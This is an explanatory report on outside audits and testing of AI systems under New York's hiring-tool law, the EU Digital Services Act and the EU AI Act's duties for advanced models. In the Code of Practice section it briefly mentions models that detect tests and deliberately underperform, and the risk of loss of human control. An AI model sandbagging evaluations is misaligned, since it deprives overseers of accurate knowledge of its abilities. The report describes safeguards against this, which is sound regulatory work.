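| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching the duties on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving false or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. For the second and third rows, the Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat bigger firms, called small mid-caps. If the supplier of the ranking tool is a small company with €20 million in turnover, it can be fined at most €600,000 for skipping its conformity assessment. A large company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million. Notified bodies can also be fined for neglecting their duties.

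Many countries were slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This figure measures readiness imperfectly, because a country might appoint a capable authority but file the paperwork late, or name a contact point that has no AI specialists. The remaining countries have until December 2027 before they must supervise high-risk systems in the Annex III areas. In seven of those areas, the authority's inspectors may be the first outsiders to read a provider's test results.

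## Yearly outside audits in force: New York hiring tools and large online platforms in the EU

New York City and the EU already require yearly outside audits, and reports from both have been published. New York employers have needed bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. These audits calculate a set of ratios by a fixed formula. In the EU, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay an outside firm to check whether they comply with the Digital Services Act. Those audits cover dozens of legal duties, many of them vague, and the first reports came out in 2024.

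### Which employers and tools New York covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law places no duties on the companies that develop these tools. The city has little power over developers because most are based elsewhere, as Groves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*.

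The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer needs an audit if, in choosing whom to interview, it gives the ranking tool's score 50% of the weight and splits the rest between a work sample and references. A second employer using the same tool might give the score and the work sample 40% each and references 20%. It needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh the work sample, even though the tool may be just as biased. Few managers work with exact percentages, so whether an audit is required depends largely on how an employer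 describes its own hiring process.

Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the rule from January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it.

The law has two other notable gaps. It covers only software that determines at least some of the factors it uses or how much they matter, so a scoring system in which a manager sets every weight by hand is exempt, even if the manager chose the weights in order to discriminate. The law also protects only people who have applied for a job, so it doesn't cover software that decides whom to invite to apply.

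### What the auditor calculates

An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses the auditor.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women:

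- Men's selection rate: 80 / 200 = 40%
- Women's selection rate: 45 / 150 = 30%
- Women's impact ratio: 30% / 40% = 0.75

When a tool only scores candidates and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In a sample of 200 men and 150 women, if 110 men and 65 women score above the median, the rates are 55% and 43.3%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.79. An early draft of the rule compared average scores instead, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the change caused delays and extra work.

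The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for each combination of these with sex, which makes 23 ratios in all. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report each group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

The data should come from real use of the tool. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data and share an audit if each employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. An auditor may use test data only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, and must explain where the test data came from.

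### Publication, notices and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary online for six months after it last uses the tool. It may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

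Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the employer's website is enough. It must explain how to request another selection process, if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one. An applicant who objects to the tool may therefore be able to avoid it only by not applying, although some descriptions of the law include a right to opt out.

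A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so *Null Compliance* put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought it unclear whether the city could fine an employer separately for each applicant. Fines per applicant would make the total much higher.

### A law without a pass mark

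Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.75 or even 0.2 does not violate it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives an example audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of the highest-scoring groups. The employer could publish this result and keep using the tool.

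Under US employment law, an employer may still have to justify a ratio below the 0.8 rule of thumb. Lawmakers hoped that applicants would read the published audits and avoid unfair employers, and that employers would then demand fairer tools. But an employer with a poor result has to publish numbers that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against it. If it breaks the city's law by not publishing, it faces at most a modest fine, which could be much less than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

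Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Nobody outside the company knows why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the impact ratio cannot detect

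The ratio compares how often a tool picks people from different groups, but does not measure whether it picks the right people. Given enough applicants, a tool that chose at random would have ratios close to 1, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to well-qualified applicants. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is biased either, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. To tell the difference, an auditor would need data on how well people perform once hired, which the law does not require.

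The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that rejects almost everyone over 50 or gives low scores to people with a speech impairment.

For scoring tools, the published ratio can also differ from the ratio among the people the employer interviews. In the example above, the women's ratio was 0.79 because the auditor counted everyone who scored above the median. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is zero, but the published figure is still 0.79.

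Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different settings, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At the first, the tool selects 60 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.5 for women. At the second, it selects 30 men and 60 women. Their joint audit shows that the tool selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.

Small groups make the ratios unreliable. The imaginary culture-fit audit includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had, their ratio would have been 0.44 instead of 0.33. The comparison group can also be tiny. One of the highest-scoring groups in the example has only four members. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that choosing the comparison group after seeing the results undermines the statistics. In a small sample, the top group may have scored highest partly by luck, which would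 make the other groups' ratios too low.

### How many employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance*, students at Cornell University looked for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Most of the employers in the sample had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and also emailed the employers.

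| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average, and they confused bias audits with privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. The search could not find notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses, where hiring software may be more or less common.

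A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. If that is true, the law changed the employer's behaviour in a way that a count of published audits would not show.

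The weighting rule makes violations hard to prove. A rejected applicant would have to show that the employer used the tool and gave its score more weight than any other factor. The evidence is in the employer's internal instructions and its recruiters' habits, which applicants cannot see. Applicants also have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply to it.

### What the published audits contain

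In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. According to an industry report, over 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, though such software often falls outside the law.

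In the 2025 study, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386, but the findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 because they belong to the groups with the highest selection rates. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, 46% of audits would contain at least one ratio below that level. The 2025 study also covered a longer period and many more audits.

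All the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, possibly in part because some groups were small.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Suppose the earlier example of 200 men and 150 women also included 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 200, or 22.5%, and their ratio 0.56. If all 50 were women it selected, their rate would be 95 / 200, or 47.5%, higher than the men's.

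With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, many reassuring ratios could be wrong.

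Some of the audits were poor. One used scores from a random number generator as test data, so its results were not evidence about the tool. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest rate. Auditors often interpreted the comparison group differently, for example in which groups they included when looking for the highest rate.

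Several large employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the figures in those audits are identical. The rules on pooling may well explain this, but JetBlue applicants cannot tell from the company's audit how much of it concerns JetBlue.

The yearly requirement has also had limited effect. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 updates for only 13. Some employers without an update may have stopped using the tools. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones, which makes a yearly audit much less useful.

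### What the auditors say

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most auditors liked the idea behind the law but thought it did not work well. A major difficulty was getting data. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it, citing trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee described the vendor as the only adversary and said auditors had to be aggressive to get what they needed.

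Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they use the data they receive. The same interviewee said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city does not allow this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is roughly evenly split.

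The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should be. Some prepared clients for audits, some conducted them, and others advised on fixing problems or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. A few companies had used another of their departments as the "independent" auditor, which seems to conflict with the city's rule against auditors employed by the company. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice and believed that auditors should not.

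One interviewee said the audits had also led clients to document their AI systems and staff to discuss responsible use. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. These accounts come from people who sell audits and related advice, so they benefit if people believe audits help. Their criticism of the law is more convincing because the law brings them business.

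### Enforcement by the city

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends mostly on complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, the published summary or the notices. People can do this only if they know about the tool.

Even people who did know had trouble complaining. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's website also gave unclear instructions for complaining. In December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of the many potential problems, described earlier, that the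 department had overlooked in published audits. Gerchick and colleagues had not heard of any enforcement action under the law when they published their study in mid-2025.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to send complaints to the right staff, train those staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could make the most difference, because they would let the department test an employer's claim that a score carries little weight.

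Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale reports that the department now has a research and analytics division for complex, data-driven investigations, and that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A subpoena for an employer's instructions to its recruiters could settle whether the law applies. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

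Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October, days after a speech stressing enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The council has also ordered a study and public report on how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). The study could show how many employers use these tools, a number researchers have lacked from the start, but it would not by itself change the definition that lets so many employers exempt themselves.

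### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU avoids New York's uncertainty about who is covered. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their user numbers, and the European Commission designates the services that must follow these rules. It named the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Google Search and Wikipedia.

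Article 37 requires an outside audit of each designated service at least once a year, at the company's expense. The audits cover nearly all of the service's duties under the DSA, including how it handles illegal content, advertising and the protection of children, as well as any voluntary codes of conduct it has signed up to under the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) describes the aim more narrowly, as making sure that a platform applies its content moderation policies.

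They also cover recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the videos, posts or products a user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. It must also assess whether its systems contribute to "systemic risks", such as harm to children's health or to elections, and take reasonable and effective steps against them.

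An auditor examining a video app can fairly easily check that users can switch off personalised recommendations, by changing the setting and testing whether two accounts with very different viewing histories get the same videos. It is much harder to judge whether the company has done enough to stop the app from recommending videos about extreme dieting to teenagers. The auditor would need to know how often this happens, whether a change to the software reduced it, and how much of a reduction is enough, for which the DSA gives no figure.

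The company must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must be independent of the company and may not sell it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. A firm may audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These limits resemble the rules for financial auditors and are stricter than New York's, which mainly concern the auditor's ties during the audit.

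### Opinions, follow-up and fines

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion.

| Opinion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The service complied with every duty the auditor checked |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor recommends improvements |
| Negative | It failed to comply with at least one duty |

A single failure makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that left one required detail out of its advertising archive would get the same overall grade as one that ignored the risks to children altogether. Readers have to check the conclusions on individual duties to tell the two apart. If auditors cannot reach a conclusion on some point, for instance because they lack evidence, they must explain why.

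Unless the opinion is positive, the audit report must include recommendations and suggest a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt its own report on what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and set out another way to fix the problem. It sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information from the public version.

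The Commission decides whether to investigate after a negative opinion, so a fine is not automatic. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its duties, including the duty to be audited, and up to 1% for giving the Commission false or misleading information. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply.

The Commission can investigate and fine platforms without waiting for an audit. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed. The fine concerned misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. Audits may help the Commission decide what to investigate, but it can demand documents and inspect premises itself, and the largest cases so far have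 not depended on an auditor's findings.

### The first audits and their critics

Companies published the first round of reports around the end of November 2024. Large professional services firms did much of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a small specialist firm, audited Wikipedia and was also one of the two most common auditors in the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Otherwise, the two markets overlapped little at first. Groves and colleagues noted that the management consultancies offering DSA audits were not doing bias audits under New York's law in 2023.

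Negative overall opinions were common in that first round, partly because one failure is enough to produce one, so a platform could receive a negative opinion while meeting most of its duties. The opinions still show that auditors were willing to report failings by the companies that paid them, at least when those failings were specific and checkable. In New York, by contrast, one auditor in the collection of Gerchick and colleagues passed tools on various standards, and the researchers never saw it publish a fail.

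The weakest part of the EU audits is the criteria. Before the audit, a company tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. The auditor can recommend better ones, but an auditor with no agreed measure for a duty as open as "effective" risk reduction may end up checking whether the company followed a process. A video app could then do well on risk because it held the right meetings and documented its decisions, even if teenagers kept seeing the same harmful videos.

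Auditors could fairly answer that it is not their job to invent the law. If lawmakers do not specify how much harm is acceptable, a private firm would have little authority to set its own limit, and another firm would choose a different one. More guidance from the Commission would help, as would evidence from outside researchers, who have a separate right under the DSA to request platform data. Better criteria might also make audits easier to compare, since two firms can currently reach different opinions on similar facts without either making a mistake.

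### AI chatbots and AI search

The DSA predates ChatGPT, and a chatbot that answers only from its training does not fit neatly into the law's categories of platform and search engine, though one that searches the web fits better. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. But the service has no audit duty unless the Commission designates it, and at the end of 2025 the Commission was still examining the figures. The strictest duties start four months after designation and the first audit covers the period that follows, so even a designation in early 2026 would be unlikely to produce a published audit before 2027.

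AI features can come under the DSA's audit rules when they are built into a service that the Commission has already designated. A rival chatbot with its own app does not, even if it has just as many users as one built into a designated platform. If a designated search engine puts AI-written answers above its results, the company must include them in its assessment of systemic risks, and the auditor can examine that assessment. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its platform. It also extended its investigation of X from December 2023 to cover the platform's move to a Grok-based recommender system.

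### How the two laws compare

| | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, at first | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| What the auditor checks | One tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Nearly all of the service's duties, including those on recommender systems |
| Criteria | An exact formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, often with no numbers |
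| What the company publishes | A summary on its own website | The audit report and the company's response |
| What follows a bad result | No further duty under this law | A response within a month, and possibly an investigation |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The biggest practical difference is whether the public knows who has to publish an audit. The EU designates very large services individually, so journalists and regulators would notice if TikTok failed to publish one. If a New York employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or wasn't covered by it. New York City could hardly copy the EU's approach, because it would have to designate many thousands of employers instead of a few dozen services.

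New York's formula produces results that can be compared across audits, unlike the opinions EU auditors give on whether a platform's measures were reasonable. Readers can compare a ratio of 0.75 in one competent audit with 0.9 in another, and researchers can combine a hundred audits into one dataset. But a New York employer can publish the same poor ratio year after year, whereas the EU requires companies to respond to the auditor's findings.

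Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and stop employers from quietly replacing old results. It would still miss employers that have decided the law does not apply to them. To reach them, the city would also have to require employers to declare which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give the scores, so that inspectors could check those declarations.

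## Testing duties for the most advanced models under the EU AI Act

A language model can help someone attack a power grid even if no one has built it into a hiring tool or a large platform. The EU AI Act therefore also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus did not postpone either date.

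### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from hacking and theft.

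Article 55 sets no pass mark and does not require outside testers. Recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory passages, calls for evaluating a model before its first release "through internal or independent external testing". A developer could reasonably conclude that the Act lets it do all the testing itself.

### The Code of Practice, from risks to a release decision

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, spells out what developers should do. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, deals with systemic risk.

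Before releasing a new model, a developer that has signed the Code starts by listing the systemic risks the model could pose. The Code requires it to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public mental health. It then writes scenarios for each risk. A scenario for cyberattacks might describe a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

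The developer then analyses each risk. It collects background information, such as records of past attacks on hospitals. It also evaluates the model and works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm. From this it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a single word such as "moderate".

The developer compares the result with criteria it wrote beforehand. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For hacking, the first tier might be breaking into a poorly defended network without human help, and the second might be doing the same to a well-defended one. The developer must state in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities.

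If the developer concludes that a risk is unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It must delay or restrict the release, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The same rule applies to developing a model further and to using it inside the company, which most testing rules leave out.

Signatories choose their own tiers, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions. They must, however, justify their tiers to the AI Office. The same divergence could occur under NIST's framework, which doesn't require companies to explain their choices to anyone.

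### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate for the test setting. The developer might show this by using enough tasks, running them several times and keeping the answers out of the model's training data.

External validity means that the results are a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no security staff might still fail against a bank that has some. The developer should document such differences between the test and real conditions. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. One way to demonstrate reproducibility is to give the AI Office the test code and data.

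The developer must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities. If the scenario involves a skilled criminal gang, the testers must be at least as good as that gang at getting the model to perform. They must guard against the possibility that the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. They must also attack the developer's safeguards and run some open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

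The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. By comparison, the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 had at most 15 business days of continuous access. Under the Code, testers should also get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, the model's chains of thought and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

An assessor can check the number of tasks or the days of access fairly easily, but deciding whether a test has external validity takes much more judgement, partly because the methods have limits.

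### The Model Report

The developer puts all this into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- every evaluation result relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
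- a description of the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The random samples are useful because a developer that chose the samples itself could leave out the worst answers. The AI Office can ask for many more samples. Developers may not redact the report unless a national security law requires it.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office does not have to approve it. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at release and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The public could then use a model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results.

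Developers must update the report if something undermines their reasons for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or a new ability. For their most capable models, they must normally also update it every six months. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

The public sees much less of the report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary that omits sensitive commercial information, and they do so only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

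### Independent external evaluators

The Code goes beyond Article 55 on outside testing. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of model testing and good information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need. The developer must give them the same adequate access and time as its own teams, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

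The Code defines "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition would exclude a subsidiary or a consultant who works under the developer's direction. It is less clear whether it would exclude an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer, because the Code does not specify when payment becomes dependence.

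The AI Office is trying to define "qualified independent external evaluator" more precisely. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested changes to the criteria, including those for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its current views in October but may still revise them.

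Signatories must also let independent evaluators test a model for free after its release. The evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can publish their findings, and the developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The agreements described earlier between developers and groups such as METR leave such terms to negotiation, so this rule gives evaluators a better starting position.

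### How wide the two exceptions are

A signatory can skip the outside tests before release in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different scenario for harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, and the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

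Suppose a developer's model from early 2025 solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. The developer can probably use the exception for hacking if it releases a cheaper model that solves 39%, but it cannot use it for a new flagship model that solves 75%. The exception therefore does little to excuse models that advance the state of the art, and outside testers can concentrate on those.

The choice of reference model is a weaker point. The developer may choose any model that was on the market before the Code came out, even one that no outsider ever tested, as long as it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. The developer may also ignore minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The Code does not clearly stop the developer from using an exempted model as the reference for the next one, so a series of small gains could add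 up to a much more capable model that no outsider had tested before release.

The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly use this exception for most risks, since several outside groups already test their models. A small company could use it more plausibly, as could a developer assessing a risk that few evaluators know well. But the developer decides who is qualified and what terms to offer, and a company that offered too little money or demanded too much secrecy might find no evaluator. The AI Office's scoring system could help, because a developer would struggle to explain why it had turned down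 an evaluator with a high score.

A developer does not need permission to use either exception. It only has to explain its decision in the Model Report, so the AI Office may not learn until the day of release that no outsider tested the model.

### Who signed, and what the others must prove

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 28 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small firms whose models are unlikely to pose systemic risks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

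The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Doing so saves them paperwork and makes their legal position more predictable, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard would carry more weight because it would create a formal presumption of compliance.

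Signing has two further benefits. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has also promised to trust signatories more, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

Meta still has to obey Article 55. If it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must evaluate the model and show the Commission that its own methods are an adequate alternative to the Code. Meta has not committed under the Code to use outside evaluators, and Article 55 does not expressly require them. However, the AI Office calls outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risks and bases this view on Article 55. A company that relied only on its own staff would have to persuade the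 AI Office or a court that it did not need outside evaluators.

### What the AI Office can do

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act set out the AI Office's powers over these models (European Commission online edition).

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To assess whether a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
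| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose fines | After an intentional or negligent breach |

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when the European Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the same access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests officials are running. METR got "employee-like access" at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, whereas a developer that refuses the Commission can be fined.

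The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or other developers in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because they have worked for the companies they would be testing.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and legal representatives, but oddly does not list Article 55 alongside them. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after it carries out an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without such an evaluation.

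The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests any measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission stop a model from going on the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A developer might challenge this power in court, since Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

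Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a developer breaks its duties, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request for measures. The law firm Freshfields also reads the article as setting a single cap. Article 101 contains no lower tier for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

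A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing to let officials test its model. The ceiling is harsher relative to turnover for small companies because Article 101, unlike the rules on high-risk systems, has no lower cap for them. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million. But any fine must be proportionate, and the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

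### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The AI Office asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler adds that companies whose models pose systemic risks also got questions about Article 55.

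In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Signatories should already have explained their choice of evaluators in their Model Reports, so the AI Office can compare their answers with those reports, but it has no such reports for companies that did not sign.

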